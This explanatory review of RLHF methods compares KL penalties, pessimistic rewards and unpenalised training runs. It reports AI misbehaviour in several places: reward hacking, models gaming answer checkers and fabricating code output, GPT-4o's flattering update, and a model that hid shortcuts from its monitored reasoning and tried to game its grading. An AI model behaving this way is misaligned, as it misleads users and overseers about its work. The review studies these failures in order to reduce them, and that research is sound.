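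| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 |

On helpfulness prompts, IBL beat the KL penalty by 34 to 46 points but led unpenalised training by only 3 to 12. Training on InfoRM without a penalty was therefore apparently much better than adding the KL penalty, though a weaker KL penalty might have done less harm. On harmlessness prompts, the order of these two methods reversed. IBL led unpenalised training by 15 to 26 points and the KL penalty by only 4 to 6, so some safeguard was clearly useful.

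Win rates during training fit this pattern. When no penalty was used, they fell sharply late in training with an ordinary reward model. With InfoRM, they held up on helpfulness prompts but still declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts. Within the same training run, the better reward model thus made a penalty almost unnecessary for helpfulness prompts but not for harmlessness prompts.

Developers can't simply add IBL to an existing reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's feature space did not reliably correspond to reward hacking.

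### Too much caution

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as reducing a policy's errors from overestimating rewards but increasing its errors from underestimating them.

Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N results show the harm that underestimation can do. The table gives percentage win rates over the supervised model for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, again judged by the larger reward model.

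| Rule | Summaries, 220 million parameters | Summaries, 3 billion | Assistant, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Most of the benefit came from averaging, which is not pessimistic. A further deduction from the averaged reward helped slightly with the smallest reward models, but with the largest ones it lost up to about two-thirds of the gain from averaging. This may explain why pessimism looked better in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where most of the reward models had only 44 million parameters and many of the labels were wrong.

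The paper that introduced IBL also compared InfoRM with ensembles that used the mean or minimum reward. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's margin of victory was smaller against the minimum for both Llama models, but smaller against the mean for Mistral and Qwen. The right amount of caution therefore differed even between models of similar size trained on the same preference data.

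Xu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too conservative. In their experiments, they found good policies so far from the reference that a strong KL penalty would have ruled them out.

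## The PET experiment: greedy optimisation of a pessimistic reward

Most experiments with pessimistic rewards kept a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues tested whether a policy still needs one. Their method, *pessimistic reward fine-tuning* (PET), trains an ordinary reward model further to reduce the lead in score it gives to responses that best-of-N selects. They then ran PPO on the new reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

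### An adversary that plays against best-of-N

Like RPO, PET uses an imaginary adversary who chooses the reward function. With L(r) for the Bradley–Terry loss and w for the adversary's weight, as before, PET solves

min over r, max over π: w · [average of r under π − average of r under π₀] + L(r).

Unlike RPO's objective, this one has no KL term. The policy π must also be a best-of-N policy that samples from a fixed base policy and selects using any reward function in the class.

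The loss L(r) limits how far the adversary can lower scores. At w = 0.1, reducing the best-of-N responses' lead from 3 points to 1 lowers the objective by 0.2, so the adversary gains only if this raises the average loss on the comparisons by less than 0.2.

Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy is trained against a reward that keeps changing. Best-of-N avoids this problem because picking the response with the highest r maximises r over any given set of N responses, so the inner maximisation needs no training. Since this selection is already optimal for r, a tiny change in r has no first-order effect through the selection, and one can treat the selected responses as fixed when computing the gradient.

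Each step of PET then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and a batch of labelled comparisons.
2. For each prompt, draw N responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw one response from the reference policy.
4. Compute w times the selected response's average lead over the reference response, and add the comparison loss.
5. Update the reward model to lower this sum.

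Xu and colleagues used N = 64 and w = 0.1. They took 0.1 from the original DPO paper, although DPO has no adversary and its comparable setting is the strength of a KL penalty. The base and reference policies were the same supervised model. The base policy sampled at temperature 0.7, which gives varied responses, and the reference policy at 0.1, which nearly always gives the most likely token. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the PPO rate. After one pass over the data, the new reward model fitted the comparisons as well as the old one.

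Developers first train a reward model in the usual way, then fine-tune it with PET, and then optimise a policy against it using best-of-N or PPO.

The three-response example shows what the adversary does to a rare, overrated response. Suppose the base and reference policies are the same, and the comparisons fix the scores of A and B at 0.5 and 0.7 but never include C, whose score starts at 1. Best-of-64 then returns C 47% of the time and leads the reference policy by 0.26 in average score. The adversary lowers C's score to 0.7, which cuts the lead to 0.12. It stops there because a lower score would reduce the reference policy's average while best-of-64 kept returning B, so the lead would grow slightly. C is now tied with B, and greedy search could return either. PET removes C's advantage, but C's score is still above its true reward of 0, so it isn't a lower bound.

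If C had a reference probability of one in a million, best-of-64 would return it only 0.006% of the time, so training the adversary would barely correct C's score. This calculation treats each response's score as separate, and a neural network may do better than it suggests. When PET lowers the scores of the selected responses, it also lowers the scores of other responses with the same features, including some that best-of-64 never samples.

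### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-N on the PET reward. They assume that all rewards in the class lie between −R and R, that the class contains the true reward, and that the data cover the policy used for comparison, which must itself be a best-of-N policy. For n comparisons and a suitable w, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(6 log(K/δ)) / (4√n).

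K is a covering number, roughly the number of clearly different reward functions in the class. C is another kind of coverage coefficient. For each reward function in the class, take the error in the comparison policy's average lead over the reference policy, and divide it by the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the comparisons. C is the largest such ratio. (The paper prints the ratio without the square root, but the proof needs it.)

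With R = 1, C = 1, log(K/δ) = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.17 on a reward scale 2 points wide. Raising C to 3 increases it to 0.85. With R = 5 and C = 1, the bound is 273 on a scale 10 points wide, so it guarantees nothing. Any crude parameter count would also put log K far above 10 for a reward model with a billion weights.

The proof starts from the usual three-part split of the regret. PET's policy π̂ is the best one for its own reward r̂, so the middle part is zero or negative. The adversary could have chosen the true reward r but preferred r̂, so r̂ can overrate π̂'s lead by at most (L(r) − L(r̂))/w. What remains is

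regret ≤ [amount by which r̂ underrates the comparison policy's lead] + (L(r) − L(r̂))/w.

If r̂ is far from the truth on the comparisons, it fits them worse than r does, and the last term becomes negative. If r̂ is close to the truth there, coverage keeps the bracket small.

This argument assumes that r̂ is the adversary's best reply to π̂. In PET, however, the adversary commits to a reward before the policy responds, as in RPO's swapped order. In the earlier example with a safe response worth 0.6, PET can therefore choose the wrong reward function, and best-of-N then returns a worthless response. Suppose the class also contains a function that ranks the safe response first but fits the data badly. The best-of-N policy for that function earns 0.6, and the data can cover it, so PET's regret against that policy is 0.6 however many comparisons there are. RPO's theorem rules this out by assuming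 that the reward class is convex or behaves as if it were. PET's proof also needs such a condition, but its theorem doesn't state one.

Xu and colleagues note that adding a KL penalty to the objective would only loosen the bound, and they take this as a sign that the penalty makes learning less efficient. But their argument compares upper bounds on regret, not actual regret. With the penalty strength in RPO's theorem, the extra term also shrinks as 1/√n, so the bound has the same rate with or without the penalty.

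Assuming that the class contains the true reward also rules out one of the main causes of reward hacking. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues treats reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification, where no reward function in the class is right. If every function in the class that fits the data rewards length, for example, the adversary has no better function to choose.

### PPO with and without a penalty

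All policies and reward models in the experiments were versions of Pythia 1B. On the TL;DR summarisation task, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows the share of comparisons the policy won and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward for PPO | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
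| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

The supervised model, before any optimisation, won 25.6%. Greedy search on the ordinary reward made the policy much worse, while greedy search on the PET reward made it much better. The 33.6-point difference between the two unpenalised runs is far too large to be due to chance.

The other differences are less certain. Every win rate against the human summaries is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that the evaluation used 500 posts. If so, each figure near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lead of 0.6 points over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty is well within sampling error, and the 4.8-point gain from removing the penalty under the PET reward is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. The experiment therefore shows that this policy did not need the penalty, but it is weak evidence that the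 penalty did harm.

Xu and colleagues base their claim that KL penalties are too conservative on an unpenalised policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 114 nats. For a 50-token summary, that is about 2.3 nats per token, so the policy typically makes each token it picks about ten times as likely as the reference policy did. But moving that far gained little over policies that stayed closer. Best-of-64 on the PET reward won 39.2% of comparisons and can't be more than 3.2 nats from its base policy. Ordinary PPO won 40.2% at 9.2 nats. The distant policy would have to beat these nearby ones clearly to show that the penalty excludes better policies.

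The theorem doesn't explain why the distant policy did well, because it covers only best-of-N policies. Best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as likely as the base policy does. A divergence of 114 nats corresponds to a coverage coefficient of at least 3 × 10⁴⁹, and a best-of-N policy would need N of about 10⁵⁰ to diverge that far. During fine-tuning, the adversary therefore received few if any responses like those of the final PPO policy. Either its corrections must have generalised to those responses, or PPO must have stopped before finding the remaining errors.

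The second explanation is plausible, because PPO still limited each update and training made only one pass over the data. Overoptimised policies often improve before they get worse, and the results cover only the end of each run, so we can't tell whether the win rate was still rising at 114 nats or had already started to fall. A distance of 114 nats also doesn't prove unusual robustness, because Wolf and colleagues' policies, trained with ordinary reward models and almost no penalty, collapsed only beyond about 200 nats.

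Running PPO at several penalty strengths would have made the experiment more informative, since β = 0.05 may suit neither reward. It would also have helped to test a reward model that gets the extra round of training on the comparisons without the adversary, because PET's improvement could come partly from that training.

### Best-of-N and the other baselines

Xu and colleagues also varied N, both during fine-tuning and when selecting responses. The table shows percentage win rates against human summaries. (The paper's caption names IMDB, but the figures match the summarisation results.)

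| Reward | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (PET) | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |

PET had a higher win rate than the ordinary reward at every N, but the ordinary reward's win rate never fell as N grew, so there was no visible overoptimisation for PET to prevent. PET's lead was largest at N = 16, where selection exploits a reward model least, and smallest at N = 128. PET therefore seems to have improved how the reward model ranks typical responses, more than it protected against extreme ones. The PPO results with a KL penalty don't support that interpretation, because those policies also stayed fairly close to the reference and the PET reward did 4.2 points worse than the ordinary one. With about 500 comparisons per figure, chance could account for some of this inconsistency.

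On IMDB, the model's task is to write a positive continuation of a film review's opening. The same language model labelled the training preferences and scored the final continuations, so the test score is the true reward by construction. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by using only about a quarter as much data as the original DPO experiment.

They repeated the main comparisons with a second random seed. In the next table, figures with a ± are means over two seeds with standard errors, and the others come from one seed.

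| Method | Win rate against human summaries (%) | PET with PPO's win rate against the method (%) | Positive sentiment on IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 25.6 | 72.0 | 89.6 |
| Best-of-64, ordinary reward | 32.0 | 61.6 | 90.7 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.5 ± 0.3 | 57.2 ± 0.0 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |
| DPO | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 95.0 ± 0.0 |
| RPO | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 62.0 ± 3.6 | 93.1 ± 0.4 |
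| χPO | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 55.0 ± 2.2 | 93.0 ± 0.2 |
| PET with PPO | 41.4 ± 0.6 | – | 96.1 ± 2.2 |

The head-to-head result against PPO with a KL penalty is the best evidence that PET produces better summaries. The judge preferred PET's summary 57.2% of the time with both seeds. PET beat human summaries 40.8% of the time and PPO beat them 40.2% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry formula PET should beat PPO only 50.6% of the time. The judge's preferences therefore don't fit a single quality score. It may have responded to some feature, such as length or style, that matters more when it compares two models' summaries than when it compares a model's summary with a person's.

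PET scored 50.1% against DPO with the first seed and 51.2% on average, which is about even. DPO has a KL penalty built into its loss, so the evidence doesn't show that dropping the penalty beats every method that keeps one.

The IMDB result depends heavily on the seed. PET scored 98.3% with the first seed, well above DPO's 95.0%, but the reported mean implies only about 93.9% with the second, which is below DPO. The metric also measures only sentiment, so a high score doesn't show whether the unpenalised policy still writes readable reviews. Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised GPT-2 produced gibberish that got a near-perfect sentiment score.

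InferenceTimePessimism is missing from the table. Xu and colleagues could generate only 64 responses per prompt, compared with 8,192 in the method's original experiments. With 64 responses it had a low win rate, and they left it out because the test probably underestimated it. This was fair, but it means there is no reported comparison between PET and the method whose theory most directly concerns best-of-N with an imperfect reward. Xu and colleagues did compare PET with χPO, using their own implementation because the original code was unavailable.

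Xu and colleagues acknowledge the small models and the limited set of tasks as limitations, which they attribute to limited computing resources. They also restrict their claims to offline training, where nobody collects new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Regularising the reward instead of the policy

A KL or chi-squared penalty regularises the policy by penalising some distributions over responses regardless of their predicted reward. PET instead regularises the reward model, then optimises the policy against it without a penalty. The final PPO stage is greedy, so "no regularisation" describes that stage accurately, but not the whole procedure, because the adversary keeps the reward from favouring selected responses too much and the comparison loss keeps the adversary from distorting the reward.

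The strength of this regularisation has to come from somewhere, just as β does. Suppose the reference policy always gives one response, best-of-N can also find a second, and labellers prefer the second with probability p. With unlimited comparisons, PET's solution for p above 0.5 + w satisfies

σ(gap between the two scores) = p − w.

At w = 0.1, if labellers prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the scores predict only 65%. If they prefer it 60% of the time or less, the two scores become equal and greedy search no longer favours the better response. More data would not help unless w also shrank, as it does in the theorem. PET can therefore be too cautious even about responses that the data cover perfectly, where an uncertainty penalty would vanish.

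Yu and colleagues draw the same distinction for best-of-N. They object that InferenceTimePessimism penalises all unusual responses alike, including good ones whose scores are probably right. But the results of their own uncertainty deduction make the two approaches look less distinct. They trained their uncertainty network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then used it on other tasks as well. The table shows percentage accuracy at N = 512.

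| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Learned reward minus uncertainty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, selection did best when it ignored the learned reward and chose the response with the lowest uncertainty. Uncertainty is lowest when a network trained on the language model's typical output can most easily predict the response's features. The uncertainty score therefore partly favours responses close to the reference policy's usual output. A KL penalty also favours such responses, but it measures closeness by probability instead of by the reward model's features.

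The IBL penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also combines regularisation and pessimism. The proof that it amounts to pessimism assumes that the reward is linear in the features and that the error in its weights is bounded.

This is less true of PET, because its adversary responds to whatever best-of-N selects and its final policy moved very far from the reference. But PET still depends on the reference policy, because best-of-N can select only responses that the supervised model produces, and those responses determine which errors PET corrects.

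### Later work

A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 with the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary". It adds the finding that the ordinary reward model favours long responses, while the PET reward shows little such bias. This would matter because ensembles rely on disagreement, which PET doesn't, so they can't correct a preference for length that all their members share. If best-of-N keeps choosing responses that are longer than the reference policy's, the adversary can reduce their reward advantage by giving length less weight, as long as the reward still fits the comparisons. This could also help explain why PET's corrections still worked at 114 nats, since PPO would gain less by making summaries longer.

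As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison with and without the KL penalty. Related work has mostly kept the penalty. Hahami and colleagues cite PET as a way to build pessimism into the reward model but keep the policy's KL penalty in their own method. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward over an ensemble and also subtracts a KL penalty.

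Other researchers have also used the policy to find errors in the reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy is used to find responses that reveal the reward model's weaknesses, within a KL constraint, and the reward model is then corrected on those responses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar adversarial method for learning a reward model that is robust to the policy trained on it. This method needs new human feedback to find the reward model's error, which is unknown in RLHF. PET needs no new labels because it lowers the scores of selected responses whether or not those scores are wrong, and it relies on the old comparisons to limit the damage.

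*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) comes closest to a further test on larger models. It trains reward models on adversarial examples and uses them to optimise Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A language model judge preferred these policies to those trained on ordinary reward models, and they tended to stay closer to the reference policy. The more robust reward also reduced this drift in Xu and colleagues' unpenalised runs, from 192.6 to 114 nats. But the Llama experiments all used a KL penalty, at one of two strengths, so they don't show whether a more robust reward would have been enough without one.

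## Published training runs without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested greedy search on models with 1 billion parameters. Developers have trained much larger models with neither a KL penalty nor a pessimistic reward, mostly on mathematics and programming. In most of these runs, a program checked each answer, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

### Reasoning runs that dropped the penalty

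*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training recipe that several later developers partly adopted. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a modified version of GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. A response earned 1 point if its final answer was correct and lost 1 point otherwise. The team preferred this rule to a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking.

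DAPO omits the KL term, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point. But a large movement only shows that a penalty would have restrained the policy. Whether the movement is safe depends on the reward. The reward comes from a checking program that can misread formulas, so DAPO rewrites its problems to make every answer an integer. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c.

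The trained model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The team added five changes one at a time. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping prompts whose sampled responses were all correct or all wrong. No step tested removing the KL term by itself. *UloRL* (2025) also omits the KL term.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they tested a KL term in the training loss, a KL deduction from the reward, and no penalty. Training with no penalty gave the best average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Both forms of penalty also slowed training and used extra computation. In a similar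 comparison on a Llama 3.1 model, training without the KL loss did better. The results are presented as training curves, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

The 32-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 55.1% and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 69.2%. Training on mathematics and reasoning puzzles without the penalty did not reduce general ability, at least on this test.

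A reward that checks only the final answer can still be hacked, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a valid derivation. Hu and colleagues' claim that such a simple reward leaves no room for reward hacking is therefore too strong. They did reduce the risk by leaving out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program could not assess reliably.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, leaves the KL term out of reasoning training without giving a reason or comparing results with and without it. The company focused on making rewards accurate. In science training, a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice questions worked better than a larger mixture of uneven quality. For instruction following, Zhipu combined fixed rules with a reward model and a critique model, and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps. A final stage penalised faults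 such as mixed languages and excessive repetition, using prompts that tend to provoke them.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained reasoning models without a KL penalty, even though part of the reward came from a language model. Programs checked the mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks, but about 21,000 of the 105,000 training prompts were general chat, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters graded each response between 0 and 1. The developers removed the penalty to allow larger changes to the policy, and they state that this caused neither overoptimisation nor instability.

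Their other results qualify that statement. When they trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, scores on such instructions rose, but scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this. The mixed run earned lower training rewards in each domain than runs on that domain alone, but did about as well or better on the tests, so some of the extra reward in the single-domain runs was probably overoptimisation.

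During longer training on the mixture, the chat score fell as well. The table follows the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

The chat score fell by 9.5 points even though the reward included a judge of chat quality. Repeated AlpacaEval runs on the same model typically vary by about 1.2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. However, AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, which may score a different style more highly. Without a matching run that kept the KL term, we can't tell whether a penalty would have prevented the fall, or how much it would have lowered the mathematics scores.

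### Runs that keep the penalty or vary it

DeepSeek kept the KL term and adjusted its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. DeepSeek also corrected how it estimates the penalty, which affects how to interpret comparisons between runs with and without the penalty.

GRPO usually estimates the divergence from each sampled token as

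ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π₀/π.

This expression equals KL(π ‖ π₀) when averaged over the policy's own samples. But training uses its gradient, and differentiating the expression without accounting for the samples' dependence on the policy gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π). When β is small, a run with this KL term therefore gets much less protection against rare, overrated responses than the usual KL penalty would give at the same β. DeepSeek restores the missing part of the gradient by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

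*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared biased and unbiased gradients for the KL term on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using β = 0.1. The biased version did worse than every unbiased one. A KL term can therefore look harmful because it was implemented incorrectly. This doesn't fully explain the results of Hu and colleagues, who also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward, a method that gives the correct gradient in its simplest form.

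A KL term can also help when the reward is perfectly accurate. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports small experiments in which GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward was sparse and came at the end of the task. The penalty measured the distance from the policy that had produced the current batch of responses. It kept training stable while the policy learned from the same batch several times, but did not tie the policy to a fixed reference.

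| Training run | Reward | KL setting | Stated reason | Test of the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Answer check, with a deduction for length | None | Reasoning models move far from the start anyway | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Answer check | None | Better results, faster training, less tuning | No KL did best with 7 billion parameters |
| *GLM-4.5*, reasoning stage | Mostly programmatic checks | None | None | None |
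| *Olmo 3* | Programmatic checks, and a language model judge for chat | None | Allows larger updates | Reports no harm, without figures |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Differs by domain | Differs by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Domains benefit from different strengths | Reports a benefit, without figures |

### Checked answers and learned scores

JetBrains used programmatic checks to train the coding model described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), because every training prompt had a clear test of correctness. It therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated training.

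An answer check typically gives only two scores, so a wrong answer that passes can at most tie with a correct one. This rules out the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and once in a million samples it produces a wrong answer that the program accepts. The exact KL-penalised solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so correct answers stay 200,000 times as likely as the accepted wrong answer for any β. With a learned reward, however, C becomes more likely than B as β falls, because C scores higher.

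Without a penalty, every mixture of passing answers is optimal in theory. The gradient ascent described earlier, with a separate weight for each response, favours whichever passing response is already more common. Dropping the penalty is therefore less risky when the model already solves the problem fairly often.

The danger is greater on hard problems. If the reference policy produces a correct answer only once in ten million samples, the loophole is ten times as likely as a correct answer, and a KL penalty preserves that ratio too.

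| β | Share of correct answers | Share of loophole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 90.7% |

A strong penalty suppresses the loophole here only by suppressing the correct answers equally. These calculations treat each problem separately, but in a neural network, a trick the policy learns on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

Pessimism based on statistical uncertainty doesn't help much either. A program gives the same response the same score every time, so an ensemble of identical checkers would never disagree. A deduction based on counts would be large while the loophole was rare but would shrink as the policy used it more often. The error comes from a case the designer did not foresee, and more scores from the same program do not reveal it.

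Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such loopholes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building them into a correct checker. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an Olmo model with 7 billion to add and subtract decimals. With the correct checker, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Training took longer but reached almost the same accuracy when the checker made random errors or rejected correct answers in a particular format.

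Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding "python" did more damage because it reinforced a way of answering that usually gave wrong results.

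A checker's initial error rate did not predict how accurate the trained models became. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number, on either side. Another accepted errors on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who measures a checker's accuracy on the initial policy's responses could therefore choose the worse checker.

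Improving the checker helped more than training for longer. Using the correct checker at one step in ten largely prevented accuracy from stalling, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept the accepted word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Mixing in correct checks requires a reliable second checker, which is easy to provide for arithmetic but hard for an essay or a large software project.

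### Judges, user feedback and production incidents

Training without a penalty has worked less well with learned rewards than with rule-based ones, and Ackermann and colleagues warn against carrying the practice over. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because it had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking at large scale. It also gave up on scoring individual reasoning steps with a model, partly because it considered reward hacking inevitable there. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes both explanations from DeepSeek's report.

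Adding a KL penalty does not always solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with a judge based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge. The policies showed similar reward hacking at KL strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. But in the mathematics experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, a KL penalty preserved most of the larger policy's accuracy. Their judge had the correct answer to each problem, so the policy may have been able to avoid the judge's errors more easily by staying near the reference policy.

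In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) also train with a learned reward and no explicit KL penalty, but they alter the reward to guard against its errors.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked positive, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

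The account describes the mix of rewards but gives no KL setting, so we can't tell from it whether a stronger penalty would have helped. Lowering the reward where data is scarce probably would not have helped. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, and if many of them reward agreement, more ratings give a more precise estimate of what users reward but not a better measure of quality. This resembles Wahi's example, in which the reward model overrates the most common response.

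Google reported a different kind of error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty therefore reduced open discussion of shortcuts more than it reduced the shortcuts themselves. Google also found that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

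The Google incident involved a penalty on the reward, not a KL penalty on the policy. It points to a risk in lowering the reward for suspicious behaviour, as Baldo and colleagues do during training. If the detector covers only part of the behaviour, the policy can still earn the reward by changing just that part.

### What still limits the policy

Training runs without a KL term differ in their remaining restraints. *DAPO* makes 16 updates from each batch of responses, so PPO-style clipping matters. It raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, because the usual limit made it hard for rare tokens to become more common and the policy's responses became nearly identical. It also deducts reward for length, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching a full point at 20,480. A correct answer halfway between those lengths earns 0.5 instead of 1.

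Hu and colleagues came closer to greedy search. They made only one policy update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The main remaining limits were the learning rate and the number of steps. Their learning rate was one millionth, and their optimiser changes each weight by at most roughly that amount per step, so no weight could move by much more than 0.001 over the 1,200 steps of the largest run. Small changes to billions of weights can still alter behaviour greatly, but such a run stops long before it has searched all possible responses.

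Developers also increasingly generate responses and update the policy at the same time, as in *Olmo 3* and the agent training of *GLM-5* (2026). Some responses then come from an older version of the policy, so limits on probability ratios take effect more often.

The choice of training data also restrains the policy, without adding a penalty to the objective. *Olmo 3* removed prompts that its smaller reasoning model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, and mixed domains so that gains in one were less likely to hurt performance in another. Hu and colleagues left out problems that their program could not grade. Both choices, made before training begins, reduce the opportunities for reward hacking.

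Final scores from these runs are weak evidence about the effect of the KL term. *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* scored 50% and 48% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's earlier run from the same base model scored 47%. *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* both omit the KL term, but they differ in algorithm, data, reward and number of updates per batch. Any such choice could explain a difference of one to three points from DeepSeek's run.

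Published runs are also a selected sample. Developers usually try many settings on smaller models, stop the runs that go wrong and release a checkpoint that did well on their tests. A release shows that a recipe without a KL penalty can work, but not how many similar attempts collapsed first. Choosing a checkpoint by its test scores is itself a safeguard, because it is a form of early stopping.
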